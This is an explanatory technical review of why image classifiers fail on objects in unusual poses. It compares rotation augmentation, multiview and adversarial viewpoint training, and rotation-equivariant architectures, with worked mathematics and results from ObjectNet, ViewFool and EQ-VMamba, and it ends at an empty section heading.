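# Whether rotation augmentation, multiview training and equivariant architectures fix pose failures in image recognition

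## Pose failures and the three remedies

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "school bus" or "teapot". Most classifiers are neural networks trained on labeled pictures. The standard dataset is ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and a separate validation set. Accuracy on ordinary test images like those in the validation set is called clean accuracy. People tend to photograph objects in their usual positions, so a classifier can do very well on ImageNet's buses and still fail on a bus that has rolled over.

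Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) produced this failure in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They rendered pictures from 3D computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus, and showed them to Inception-v3, a Google classifier with 77% accuracy on ImageNet. The network labelled the front view of the bus correctly, but got it wrong when they flipped the bus over or brought it too close to the camera. With all 30 objects upright and seen from twelve directions at three distances, the network labelled 83% of the pictures correctly. In random poses, the median object got its correct label in only 3.09% of pictures. Rotation doesn't explain all of that drop. The random poses also varied the object's distance and position, and the correct answers clustered at short distances, so many of the failures probably occurred because the objects were small and far away. But a rotation of about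 ten degrees was sometimes enough on its own to change a correct label to a wrong one.

### Kinds of rotation

An object's pose is its orientation relative to the camera, and the viewpoint is the camera's position and direction relative to the object. Turning a bus on the spot and walking round it can give the same view of the bus, though the background and light will differ. The canonical pose is the orientation in which people usually photograph the object, and an unusual pose is far from it. Some objects, such as balls, hardly have unusual poses, and Alcorn and colleagues found the network far more accurate on ball-shaped objects across the whole range of poses.

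In-plane rotation turns the object about the camera's line of sight, as if a bus were cut out of a photo and spun on a table. The same surfaces stay visible. Image rotation turns the whole picture, including the road and the sky. The two are easy to confuse, but the difference matters for a classifier that uses the background, because an in-plane rotation can leave an upside-down bus above an upright street, while an image rotation turns the street over too. Out-of-plane rotation turns the object in depth. If the bus tips towards the camera, its roof comes into view and its wheels disappear. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tests all three separately, which few other papers do.

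What divides them mathematically is whether the old picture contains the new one. Write $I(p)$ for the colour at point $p$ of a picture. Rotating the picture by an angle $\theta$ gives

$$I'(p) = I(R_\theta^{-1}p),$$

where $R_\theta$ is the ordinary rotation of the plane. Every new pixel is an old pixel from somewhere else (apart from the corners, where some filler has to go). In-plane rotation does the same to the pixels of the object, give or take some shading. No such formula exists for out-of-plane rotation, because a photograph of the side of a bus does not contain the roof. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, make the same point when they say that simple transformations of a 2D image cannot simulate changes of viewpoint in 3D. Much of the case for and against each remedy turns on this.

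### Photographs with controlled poses

In a controlled-pose test set, the makers set or randomise each object's pose instead of gathering existing photographs. The best-known example made of real photographs is *ObjectNet*, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues described in 2019. They hired 5,982 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to photograph household objects in their own homes. Each worker picked an available object from a short list and then got three random instructions: which room to use (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), which of 50 rotations to put the object in, and whether to photograph it from the top, from the side or at 45 degrees. An animated box on the phone's screen, with labelled faces such as the front and top of a chair, showed how to turn the object and then stayed on the camera view as a guide. Workers were almost never shown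 a picture of the object they were to find, because that would have nudged them towards one kind of chair or teapot.

The workers took 95,824 photographs, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 after checking. In nearly a quarter of the submissions, the worker had photographed a screen. The 50,000 cover 313 classes, but only the 113 that overlap with ImageNet can be used to test an ImageNet classifier without modifying it.

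Barbu and colleagues deliberately released ObjectNet as a test set with no training set. When the same people collect training and test photographs in the same way, the two sets share regularities that no human would notice but a large network can exploit. A good score may then reflect how the photographs were collected more than any skill at recognising objects. For the same reason, Barbu and colleagues forbade anyone to update a model's parameters on the test photographs, though they broke this rule once themselves for a fine-tuning test. They also put a red border one pixel wide round every image to help people catch copies that leak into training data.

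Six ImageNet classifiers published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 classes. This drop cannot be attributed to pose alone, because ObjectNet also varies background, viewpoint and framing, and it shows different objects. A better ObjectNet score may therefore come from better handling of pose or of backgrounds. Barbu and colleagues split one network's scores by condition and found differences between the best and worst settings of about 20 points for rotation, 15 for background and 15 for viewpoint. They ranked the settings within each class before averaging, so chance differences between small groups of photographs widen these gaps. Workers could pose an object only to within about 20 degrees, and pose is partly tied to class because objects in some classes are harder to prop up at odd angles.

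### Rendered views, random and searched

Rendering removes most of this confusion. Given a 3D model of a bus, an experimenter can turn the bus while holding the background, light and distance fixed, so any change in accuracy comes from the turn. However, rendered images are less realistic. Alcorn and colleagues started with about 100 purchased models and kept the 30 that looked best and that the network recognised well in ordinary views. That is sensible, but it means the results describe objects that were easy to recognise to begin with.

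The experimenter must also decide which views to render. Random viewpoints estimate how often a classifier fails over some range of views. An adversarial viewpoint is one found by search because it makes a given classifier fail, so a score on such viewpoints is closer to a worst case. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, built the search that most later work uses. They first take about 100 pictures of an object from known positions and fit a neural radiance field to them, a small network that gives the colour and density at each point in space and can render the object from a new viewpoint. Six numbers describe the viewpoint: three angles of camera rotation and three of camera position. Then they look for a probability distribution $p$ over viewpoints $v$ that solves

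$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)), y)\big] + \lambda H(p).$$

Here $R(v)$ is the rendered picture, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the true label and $L$ the loss, which is large when the classifier is wrong. The entropy term $H(p)$, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards a spread of viewpoints. Without this term, the search would settle on a single bad angle. The spread is useful in practice because nobody can put a real camera at exactly the computed spot.

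ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, mislabelled 54% of renders from random viewpoints and 89% from viewpoints found by searching for errors. When the camera could rotate but not move, the figures were 52% and 84%. Dong and colleagues then used a phone to film eight real objects from around the computed viewpoints, and fooled the network on seven of them. It labelled a school bus (presumably a toy, since it stood on white paper) as a harmonica, and a keyboard as a crossword. It recognised the eighth object, an orange, every time, which fits what Alcorn and colleagues saw with balls.

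ImageNet-V, from the same paper, is a fixed set of such failures. It contains 10,000 renders on a white background, 100 for each of 100 synthetic objects. Dong and colleagues chose the viewpoints by searching for ones that ResNet-50 would misclassify, then tested 40 classifiers on the renders. Most correctly classified 70 to 80% of ordinary views of the same objects, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V.

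ImageNet-V+, by Ruan and colleagues, is about ten times larger than its predecessor, ImageNet-V, with nearly 100,000 renders of 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet classes. Ruan and colleagues searched for viewpoints that caused errors in a different network, ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. Their search allowed several separate clusters of these viewpoints per object, while the older search allowed one.

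The viewpoints in these sets are hard for one particular network, and they fool others unevenly. Those found against ResNet-50 fooled nine other classifiers between 60% and 90% of the time. A network that does well on these sets may still fail at viewpoints they don't include. The 1,000 objects in ImageNet-V+ also appear to be the same ones that Ruan and colleagues split nine to one into training and validation sets for their method, so a classifier trained that way may already have been trained on most of them.

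### The remedies

Rotation augmentation is the easiest of the three remedies to implement, since it needs no new data and only a few lines of code. Each time a training image comes up, the program rotates it by a random angle and keeps its label, so the network is trained to give the same answer at every angle. But this only turns the flat image, background included, so it can't reveal parts of an object that the photograph doesn't show, such as the underside of a bus.

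Multiview training uses several images of the same object from different viewpoints, so the network sees surfaces that a single photograph misses. The images can come from video, a turntable or a renderer. The simplest method is to add them to the training set with their labels. In its survey of earlier work, *Omniview-Tuning*, a 2024 paper on models that link images and text, distinguishes this method from adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for viewpoints where the current network fails and trains the network on them. The paper argues for adversarial training, the harder method, because a dataset with many viewpoints can still easily miss the worst cases. Both methods require many views of many objects, and ImageNet mostly has one photograph of each object.

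An equivariant architecture builds a symmetry into the network, so the network has less to learn from data. Let $T_g$ be a transformation of the input, such as a quarter turn. A function $f$ is invariant if its output stays the same, $f(T_g x) = f(x)$, and equivariant if its output changes in a known way, $f(T_g x) = T'_g f(x)$. Ordinary convolutional layers are already equivariant to shifts. If a bus moves to the right in the image, the pattern of responses moves to the right too. To get the same property for quarter turns, the designer applies every learned filter in four orientations. Turning the picture then turns the response maps and reorders them in a fixed way, so averaging over positions and orientations at the end gives an answer that does not depend on the turn. This guarantee holds before the network has processed any rotated images. It covers rotations of the picture, but Ruan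 and colleagues consider invariance to viewpoint much harder to build, because standard classifiers take flat images as input and do not infer the 3D shape behind them.

They define that goal as $f(I(v_1)) = f(I(v_2))$ for any two views of the same object. A classifier that labels every image "teapot" satisfies this condition, so the measure that matters is accuracy on unusual views.

### Measuring how much a remedy fixes

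A gain of ten points means one thing when the original shortfall was twelve points and another when it was sixty. The common yardstick here is the share of the gap closed:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ref}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

$A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the classifier's accuracy on the pose test without and with the remedy, and $A_{\text{ref}}$ is its accuracy on a reference set without the remedy. In an invented example, a classifier gets 80% on the reference set and 40% on the pose test, and the remedy raises its pose test accuracy to 50%. That is a gain of 10 points on a 40-point gap, so the remedy has closed one quarter of the gap.

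The reference score should come from the same objects, shown upright with the same renderer and backgrounds, so that the two scores differ only in pose. Abbas and Deny do this by using views within 10 degrees of upright. Many papers report only ImageNet accuracy, which distorts the share because ImageNet photographs differ from renders in much besides pose. The photographs are harder because they contain clutter and several objects at once, but they are also easier because they look like the network's training data.

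The error can be an overestimate or an underestimate. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, a longer version of their earlier paper, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested several models trained on captioned images. They used ImageNet, unsearched views of their synthetic objects, and ImageNet-V+ as test sets. The last two columns below show what share of the gap a hypothetical ten-point gain on ImageNet-V+ would close under each reference.

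| Model | ImageNet | Unsearched views | ImageNet-V+ | Share, ImageNet as reference | Share, unsearched views as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 76.9% | 66.6% | 38.0% | 26% | 35% |
| BLIP-2 (ViT-G/14) | 77.4% | 83.8% | 57.9% | 51% | 39% |

The same ten points look twice as effective for BLIP-2 as for CLIP when judged against ImageNet, but almost equally effective when judged against unsearched views of the same kind of objects. The unsearched views are a much better reference than ImageNet, though they are imperfect because they come from all over the upper hemisphere and include some odd angles.

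Even with a good reference, training on renders will raise a network's score on a rendered pose test whether or not it learns anything about pose, because it also learns what renders look like. Training a second network only on renders of upright objects and comparing the two networks' scores can reveal this effect.

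## What theory says augmentation and equivariance can guarantee

### Orbits and the averaged loss

A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each member, and the result of doing any two members in a row. Turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, but turns of up to 30 degrees either way do not, because two in a row can make 60 degrees. A group acts on images when each member $g$ maps every image $x$ to an image $gx$, and applying $h$ and then $g$ gives the same image as applying the combined transformation $gh$. The orbit of $x$ is the set of all images $gx$. Under quarter turns, the orbit of a bus photograph contains four images.

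In this notation, invariance is $f(gx) = f(x)$ and equivariance is $f(gx) = g'f(x)$, with $g'$ for the matching change to the output.

Rotation augmentation never imposes either equation. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, work out what it does instead. Each training step takes a random labelled image $X_i$ and a random turn $g$, and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss $L(\theta, gX_i)$. Averaged over the random picks, these steps go down the gradient of

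$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim Q}\left[\frac{L(\theta, gX_1) + \dots + L(\theta, gX_n)}{n}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{g \sim Q}$ is the average over turns $g$ drawn from $Q$, the uniform distribution over the group $G$. For quarter turns, each image simply contributes the mean of its four losses. Augmented training is therefore ordinary training on a loss averaged over the orbit of each training image.

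That objective contains only $n$ orbits. A network can minimize it by labeling every training bus correctly at every angle, and still label a new bus differently at two angles. In practice some of the consistency carries over to similar images, but the objective doesn't determine how far. An equivariant architecture satisfies the equivariance equation for every parameter setting and every input, including a new bus or random noise.

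Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, cite work by Moskalev and colleagues, who found that networks trained with augmentation may not be equivariant outside the training distribution. They also cite Nordenfors and Flinth (2024) and Gerken and Kessel (2024), who showed that under perfect augmentation, ensembles of networks become equivariant even away from the training set. These results don't cover a network trained on its own, which is only one member of such an ensemble.

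### A group convolution worked by hand

An ordinary convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. *HexaConv* (2018), a paper on networks with hexagonal pixels, shows why this operation is not equivariant to rotation. Convolving a rotated image with a filter gives the same result as convolving the original image with the filter rotated the opposite way, then rotating the output. An ordinary network may not have that rotated filter. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, supply it by using every learned filter in all four orientations.

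A 2 by 2 image is enough to see it work. Take the image $x$ and the filter $w$:

$$x = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 3\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ -1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Larger numbers are brighter pixels, so the filter responds to a bright top over a dark bottom. Quarter turns anticlockwise give the other three filters:

$$w_{90} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \quad w_{180} = \begin{pmatrix}-1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad w_{270} = \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

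The filter is as big as the image, so it has only one position and gives one number. The unturned filter gives $4 + 3 - 1 - 0 = 6$. We then turn the image anticlockwise as well, which makes it $\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 4 & 1\end{pmatrix}$, and apply the same four filters.

| Image | $w$ | $w_{90}$ | $w_{180}$ | $w_{270}$ | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 2 | −6 | −2 | 6 |
| Turned by 90 degrees | −2 | 6 | 2 | −6 | 6 |

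The second row has the same four numbers as the first, shifted one place to the right, with the last wrapped round to the front. This shift is the $g'$ in the definition of equivariance. Taking the largest number (max pooling) discards the order, so the result is invariant. A plain average would be useless here, because the filter's weights cancel and make it zero for every image. Networks that use averaging apply a nonlinear step first, such as setting negative responses to zero, after which both rows average 2.

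Pooling can also give the same value to pictures that it should distinguish. The mirror image $\begin{pmatrix}3 & 4\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$ also has a largest response of 6, although no rotation turns it into the original. A second filter, $\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$, separates them, with a pooled value of 11 for the original and 10 for the mirror image. Real networks have many filters partly for this reason.

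On a larger image, each of the four filters slides across and produces a map of responses. In symbols, the first layer computes

$$[x \star w](g) = \sum_{y} x(y)\,w(g^{-1}y),$$

where $y$ runs over the pixels and $g$ over every combination of a shift and a quarter turn. The next layer takes this stack of four maps as its input, so its filters have four planes, and turning such a filter rotates and reorders the planes, just as turning the image does to the maps. A filter in this layer can detect, say, a wheel arch below a window in whatever orientation the pair occurs. Cohen and Welling prove that the usual nonlinear steps and pooling preserve equivariance, so a designer can stack as many of these layers as needed. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) uses the same layout for images of tissue, with channels in groups of four and pooling over orientation only in the final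 layer.

Pooling over orientation earlier in the network discards each feature's angle before later layers can use it. Those layers can detect a wheel arch and a window, but not whether the two fit together as parts of one bus. Cohen and Welling give this as their reason for preferring equivariance inside the network, and their version with early pooling did worse on rotated digits than the one that stayed equivariant.

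Each layer takes about as much computation as an ordinary layer with four times as many filters, though the four copies share one set of weights. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) restates a theorem that a linear operation is equivariant if and only if it is a group convolution, so no linear alternative with the same exact property takes less computation.

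### Angles between the quarter turns

Rotating an image by 90 degrees moves every pixel exactly onto the pixel grid, but at 45 degrees the program has to fill in the new pixels by blending neighbouring ones. Marcos, Volpi and colleagues (2016), in *Rotation equivariant vector field networks*, use this blending to rotate each filter to many angles (17 in their digit experiments). They acknowledge that this makes the equivariance approximate, except at multiples of 90 degrees. Rotation also moves the corners of a square filter outside its frame, so they use only the weights inside a circle.

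A smoother option is to build filters from circular harmonics, wave patterns of the form $e^{ij\theta}$ around a centre point. Rotating the image by an angle $\alpha$ multiplies the $j$-th coefficient by $e^{ij\alpha}$ (or its inverse, depending on convention). This changes the coefficient's phase but not its magnitude, so the magnitude is invariant to rotation by any angle. *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks* (2018) shows that these networks perform group convolution over the continuous group of rotations. But the calculation assumes a continuous image, and pixels only sample one. Cohen and Welling warn that convolution over continuous groups may be hard to approximate in an equivariant way.

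Downsampling the feature maps inside the network weakens the guarantee for shifts as well. If a layer keeps every second pixel, its output is guaranteed to be equivariant only to shifts by an even number of pixels, though it can still be equivariant to all rotations by multiples of 90 degrees.

Newer designs have the same limit. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adapts Mamba, an architecture that processes image patches in sequence along fixed paths. It uses four paths that are rotations of one another and proves that the equivariance error is zero for quarter turns.

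For a photograph tipped by 30 degrees, a quarter-turn guarantee means that the network gives the same answer, right or wrong, at 30, 120, 210 and 300 degrees. The answer at 30 degrees need not match the answer at 0, so accuracy at 30 degrees has to come from training, and augmentation can help there. Cohen and Welling note that their networks still benefit from augmentation with transformations that the architecture doesn't cover. Random rotations over a range of 90 degrees would be enough, since the architecture extends each one to the matching angles in the other three quarters of the circle.

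The guarantee also covers only rotations of the whole image. Rotating an ordinary street photograph cannot produce an upside-down bus on an upright street. Filter responses well inside the bus still rotate with it, because each filter covers only a small patch, but the network's final output also depends on responses from the street and the bus's outline. So even exact equivariance to image rotation gives no exact guarantee for in-plane rotation of an object alone.

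### Averaging over copies, and turning the image first

Two other constructions make an ordinary classifier invariant without new layers. Orbit averaging runs the classifier on every rotated copy and averages the outputs:

$$(\mathcal{O}f)(x) = \int_G f(gx)\,dQ(g).$$

Turning the input only changes the order of the copies, so the average stays the same. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, show that $\mathcal{O}f$ is the closest invariant function to $f$ in mean squared distance. They also prove that averaging lowers the squared error by exactly the size of what it removes:

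$$\mathbb{E}\,|Y - f(X)|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,|Y - \mathcal{O}f(X)|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,|f(X) - \mathcal{O}f(X)|^2.$$

This guarantee assumes that the true answer doesn't depend on the rotation, apart from random noise, and that each image is equally likely to appear at any angle. Photographs of buses badly violate the second assumption because they nearly always show the bus upright.

For example, suppose a classifier gives a bus photograph a probability of 0.9 of being a bus when upright, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 at the three other quarter turns. The average is 0.35. Over all four turns, averaging lowers the mean squared error from 0.525 to 0.4225, as the theorem guarantees. On the upright photograph alone, it raises the squared error from 0.01 to 0.4225. If the program labels the photograph a bus only when the probability is above one half, the original classifier is right at one of the four angles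 and the averaged classifier at none. Averaging makes more sense for a classifier that already does reasonably well at all angles, perhaps because it was trained with augmentation.

It also multiplies the computation needed to run the network by the number of copies. Zhao and colleagues object that the underlying network is still not equivariant and processes each copy separately, so features from different orientations can't interact.

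The other construction, canonicalisation, estimates the image's orientation $c(x)$, turns the image back to a standard orientation, and then classifies it once:

$$h(x) = f\big(c(x)^{-1}x\big).$$

The result is invariant if the estimate turns with the image, so that $c(gx) = g\,c(x)$. For the 2 by 2 image, a simple rule is to turn it until the brightest pixel is at the top left. Both the original and its turned copy then become $\begin{pmatrix}4 & 3\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$, so any classifier gives both the same output. The rule becomes unreliable when two pixels are about equally bright, because a little noise can then change the result by a quarter turn or more.

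The estimator can also be a learned network, such as the Spatial Transformer, which Marcos and colleagues describe as learning to crop and transform part of an image into a standard form. Unless the designer builds the condition on $c$ into the network, the network has to learn it, and the guarantee becomes as uncertain as with augmentation. Marcos and colleagues also note that methods that rotate the input can handle only global transformations. For example, if an image shows an upside-down bus above an upright street, an estimator that relies on the street will leave the bus upside down.

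### What invariance saves in training data

Invariance should also reduce the number of examples a classifier needs, since it doesn't have to learn each angle separately. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for augmentation. They assume exact invariance in distribution: a turned image with its label is just as likely as the original. Let $f$ be anything computed from a training example, such as its loss or gradient, and let $\bar{f}$ be its average over the orbit. Then $f$ and $\bar{f}$ have the same mean, and

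$$\mathrm{Cov}\,f(X) = \mathrm{Cov}\,\bar{f}(X) + \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{Cov}_g\,f(gX).$$

The last term is the variation along the orbits. It can't be negative, so averaging removes noise and adds no bias. Chen and colleagues use this to derive a tighter bound on the error on new data. They also derive an exact formula for how much more precise the parameter estimates become when the number of parameters is fixed and the sample is very large. The gain is large when the gradient varies a lot with angle, and zero when the gradient is the same at all angles.

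Chen and colleagues find that when the data are only approximately invariant, averaging over rotations still reduces variance but also adds bias, which depends on how far the distribution of rotated images is from the original distribution. Ordinary photographs are mostly upright, so this trade-off applies to them, and either a gain or a loss in clean accuracy from augmentation is consistent with the theory.

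For built-in invariance, Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the gain exactly in a simple model. The inputs are $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, the true function is linear and invariant, and the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. They fit a linear function to $n$ examples by least squares and compare it with its own orbit average. When $n > d + 1$, the average has a lower expected test error by

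$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n - d - 1},$$

where $\dim A$ is the number of independent directions in the weights that averaging cancels. For a 2 by 2 image under quarter turns, $d = 4$, and an invariant linear function must give all four pixels the same weight, so averaging cancels three directions. With 25 training images the gain is $0.15\sigma^2$, and with 205 it is $0.015\sigma^2$. The benefit is real but fades as the data grow. When there are fewer examples than inputs, the formula has an extra term, and there is a benefit even without noise.

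These formulas assume a linear model and Gaussian inputs, so they can't predict how many percentage points an image classifier would gain. Their baseline is also a model with neither augmentation nor built-in invariance, so they don't show how the two compare. Chen and colleagues partly answer that question for maximum-likelihood estimation, where they find that augmentation can't always match the efficiency of restricting the model to invariant solutions.

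### Learning rotation from only some classes

These theorems assume that the designer knows the symmetry and applies it to everything. Perin and Deny ask whether an ordinary network that sees some classes at every angle during training will apply what it learns from them to classes it sees at only a few angles. They compare this to a child who handles toys from all sides but sees heavy furniture from only a few.

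Their theory covers networks with infinitely wide layers. Training such a network is equivalent to kernel regression, a method that predicts the label of a new image from the training labels and a fixed measure of similarity between images. The architecture determines the similarity measure. Perin and Deny take two images from different classes, turn each to $N$ evenly spaced angles, label one class $+1$ and the other $-1$, and withhold one of the $2N$ pictures. They list the pictures alternately from the two classes and assume that the similarity of two pictures depends only on how far apart they are in the list, counting round in a circle. The error on the withheld picture is then

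$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle}.$$

The $\lambda$s are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, or equivalently the strengths of the frequencies in one of its rows. $\lambda_N$ is the eigenvalue for the fastest frequency, which alternates like the labels. The denominator is the average of all the inverse eigenvalues. The network picks the right class if the error is below 1 and the wrong one if it is above 1.

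The smallest case has two digits, each upright and upside down. Let $a$ be the similarity between pictures of different digits and $b$ the similarity between the two orientations of one digit. Each picture has similarity 1 to itself. The eigenvalues are $1 + 2a + b$, $1 - b$ (twice) and, for the alternating pattern, $1 - 2a + b$. The error is about 0.46 when $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, and the network is right, but it rises to about 3.0 when $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.3$, and the network is wrong. In the second case, an upside-down digit resembles the other digit more than it resembles itself upright. The training set shows that the other digit keeps its label when turned, but kernel regression can't apply this to the digit with the missing picture.

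More generally, the error falls when the classes are further apart and when the angles are closer together. With closely spaced angles, the withheld picture has near neighbours with the right label, so the network can interpolate between them without learning that rotation preserves identity.

Perin and Deny tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They rotated the digits in steps of 45 degrees and withheld the upright pictures of one digit. All three networks did much worse on the withheld pictures than on ordinary test pictures. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but using more angles did. In a smaller version of the test with 13 examples of each digit, a trained network's accuracy rose gradually with the number of angles, much as the theory predicted, with no sudden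 jump that would suggest it had learned the symmetry.

The same formula shows why building in the right symmetry works. If a convolutional network averages over all positions at the end, shifted copies of an image are identical under its similarity measure. This makes some eigenvalues zero and the denominator infinite, so the error for shifts is zero. The network has no such guarantee for rotations. Its errors on rotated digits were still low, though the formula tracked them less well. Perin and Deny suspect this is because small patches of a digit look alike at different angles.

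Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't built in, which is a strong claim to rest on digits. In real networks, the similarity measure changes early in training, whereas it stays fixed in an infinitely wide network, and this change might let a large network do better. The digit orbits also don't fit the circular pattern, so Perin and Deny average the similarity table to make it fit. Still, the theory makes a testable prediction for pose: showing a network some objects from all sides should help with other objects mainly where their unfamiliar views resemble views already in the training set.

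### Why a turn in depth is different

All of this assumes that a transformed image $gx$ exists. Perin and Deny distinguish symmetries that act on the image from those that act on what the image depicts, such as a 3D object turning in front of the camera. Rotations in depth are of the second kind, and for them $gx$ doesn't exist.

A mug with its handle hidden behind it and a tumbler of the same shape and colour, under the same lighting, produce the same picture $x$ from the front. After each makes a quarter turn about its vertical axis, the mug's picture shows a handle at the side and the tumbler's picture is unchanged. The turn $g$ therefore can't be a transformation of images, because $gx$ would have to equal two different pictures.

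Exact invariance to viewpoint has the same problem. An invariant classifier must give the mug the same label from the side as from the front, and it must do the same for the tumbler. Because the two look identical from the front, it must give them the same label even when the mug's handle is visible. Whenever two classes share a view, a classifier can't be both invariant across all views and right about both classes. A more sensible aim is to correctly label every view that contains enough evidence to identify the class.

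Rotation augmentation, group convolution, orbit averaging and canonicalisation all depend on computing $gx$, so none of them extends directly to rotations in depth. Multiview training needs no formula for $gx$, but its loss covers only the objects and views in the data, so it does not guarantee the same result for a new object.

One reply is that a model could infer the object's 3D shape from the picture and rotate that. Rotations do act on 3D shapes, and a network can be exactly equivariant once it has one. Let $s$ be the object, $I(s)$ its picture, and $E$ the part of the model that infers a shape from the picture. For the guarantee to reach back to the photograph, the model needs

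$$E\big(I(gs)\big) = g\,E\big(I(s)\big)$$

for every turn $g$. In words, the shape inferred from the side view must be the shape inferred from the front view, turned. Building rotation symmetry into the later layers doesn't provide this, because $E$ has to guess the hidden side. The extra assumption is that the visible part of an object, together with what the model has learned about similar objects, determines the rest well enough. That is plausible for a bus, since most things that look like the front of a bus have the rest of a bus behind them. It fails for the mug, unless the model gets a second view. Models with built-in 3D structure therefore depend on how well they guess, and only experiments can measure that.

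### When the angle is part of the answer

Invariance can destroy information even when $gx$ exists. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a classifier that is exactly invariant to half turns must give both the same label, however it is trained. If every 9 were an exact upside-down 6 and all ten digits were equally common, the best such classifier would get 90% of upright digits right, because it could identify the other eight digits but would mislabel half of the sixes and nines. Real handwriting may contain some other clue, such as a curved tail, but the network would have to rely on it to tell the two digits apart.

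Rotation augmentation over the full circle produces much the same result. The network receives identical pictures labelled 6 half the time and 9 half the time, so it minimizes the average loss by giving each label a probability of one half.

An equivariant network can preserve the difference between a 6 and a 9 up to its last layer, since the order of its responses still records the angle. Zhao and colleagues note that one can always get an invariant output from an equivariant representation, but not the other way round. If the final layer uses the four orientations separately instead of pooling them, the network can tell the two digits apart, but its output is no longer guaranteed to be invariant.

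Augmentation also lets the designer limit the range of rotations. Random turns of up to 30 degrees either way leave sixes and nines distinct. An exactly equivariant architecture can't be limited to that range, because a group that contains a 30-degree turn also contains all its multiples, including 180 degrees. For photographs, a limited range preserves any evidence in which way up an object is, but it gives the network no training on upside-down objects, such as an overturned bus.

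## Experiments on rotation in the image plane

### Four ranges of augmentation on ImageNet-100

Zhao and colleagues compared augmentation with equivariance on photographs. They used VMamba, an ordinary Mamba network, and EQ-VMamba, their version with exact equivariance to quarter turns. They trained both from scratch on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, about 130,000 training photographs and 5,000 validation photographs. They repeated the training with four ranges of random rotation: none, and up to 30, 120 or 180 degrees in either direction. Then they measured accuracy on the validation photographs, both upright and rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

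| Rotation in training | VMamba, upright | VMamba, 90° | VMamba, 180° | VMamba, 270° | EQ-VMamba, all four angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.96% | 76.44% | 74.86% | 76.84% | 88.54% |
| Up to 30° | 87.80% | 77.82% | 75.72% | 76.96% | 88.58% |
| Up to 120° | 86.52% | 84.20% | 79.12% | 83.28% | 88.44% |
| Up to 180° | 86.50% | 85.34% | 85.18% | 85.00% | 88.48% |

Without rotation in training, VMamba loses about 12 points when the photographs are turned on their side or upside down. Both tests use the same photographs, so the upright score is an unusually good reference. When the three turned scores are averaged, augmentation over the full circle closes 77% of the gap to VMamba's upright score, the 120-degree range closes 52%, and the 30-degree range only 7%. EQ-VMamba closes 105% of the gap without rotation augmentation. This exceeds 100% because EQ-VMamba also beats VMamba on upright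 photographs, though only by 0.58 points, or 29 of the 5,000 photographs, which could be due to chance.

The 120-degree range included quarter turns in both directions but no half turns. VMamba's accuracy rose by 7.8 points at 90 degrees and by 4.3 points at 180, so only part of the benefit carried over to an angle outside the training range. Perin and Deny's theory would predict something like this.

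Full-circle augmentation also lowered VMamba's score on upright photographs by 1.46 points. Part of the reason may be that the augmented network had more to learn in the same 300 passes through the data. The experiment does not show whether longer training would recover the lost points.

Augmentation did not make VMamba's outputs consistent under rotation either. Zhao and colleagues measured the normalised squared difference between the outputs for each photograph before and after rotation. The difference was 0.45 for VMamba trained without rotations and still 0.18 when training included rotations through the full circle. For EQ-VMamba it was 0.0003, which they attributed to rounding in the software.

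This inconsistency matters if a classifier has to be right at every angle. With full-circle augmentation, VMamba mislabels between 13.5% and 15% of the photographs at each of the four angles. Its worst-case accuracy, the share of photographs it gets right at all four angles, could be anywhere from 42%, if the failures never overlap, to 85%, if it fails on the same photographs every time. The table doesn't show where in this range the true figure lies. EQ-VMamba gives the same answer to a photograph at all four angles, so its worst-case accuracy equals its average. Engstrom and colleagues drew attention to this kind of worst case in 2017, when they searched small rotations and shifts of each image for one that would fool a classifier.

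### Size, speed and the averaging alternative

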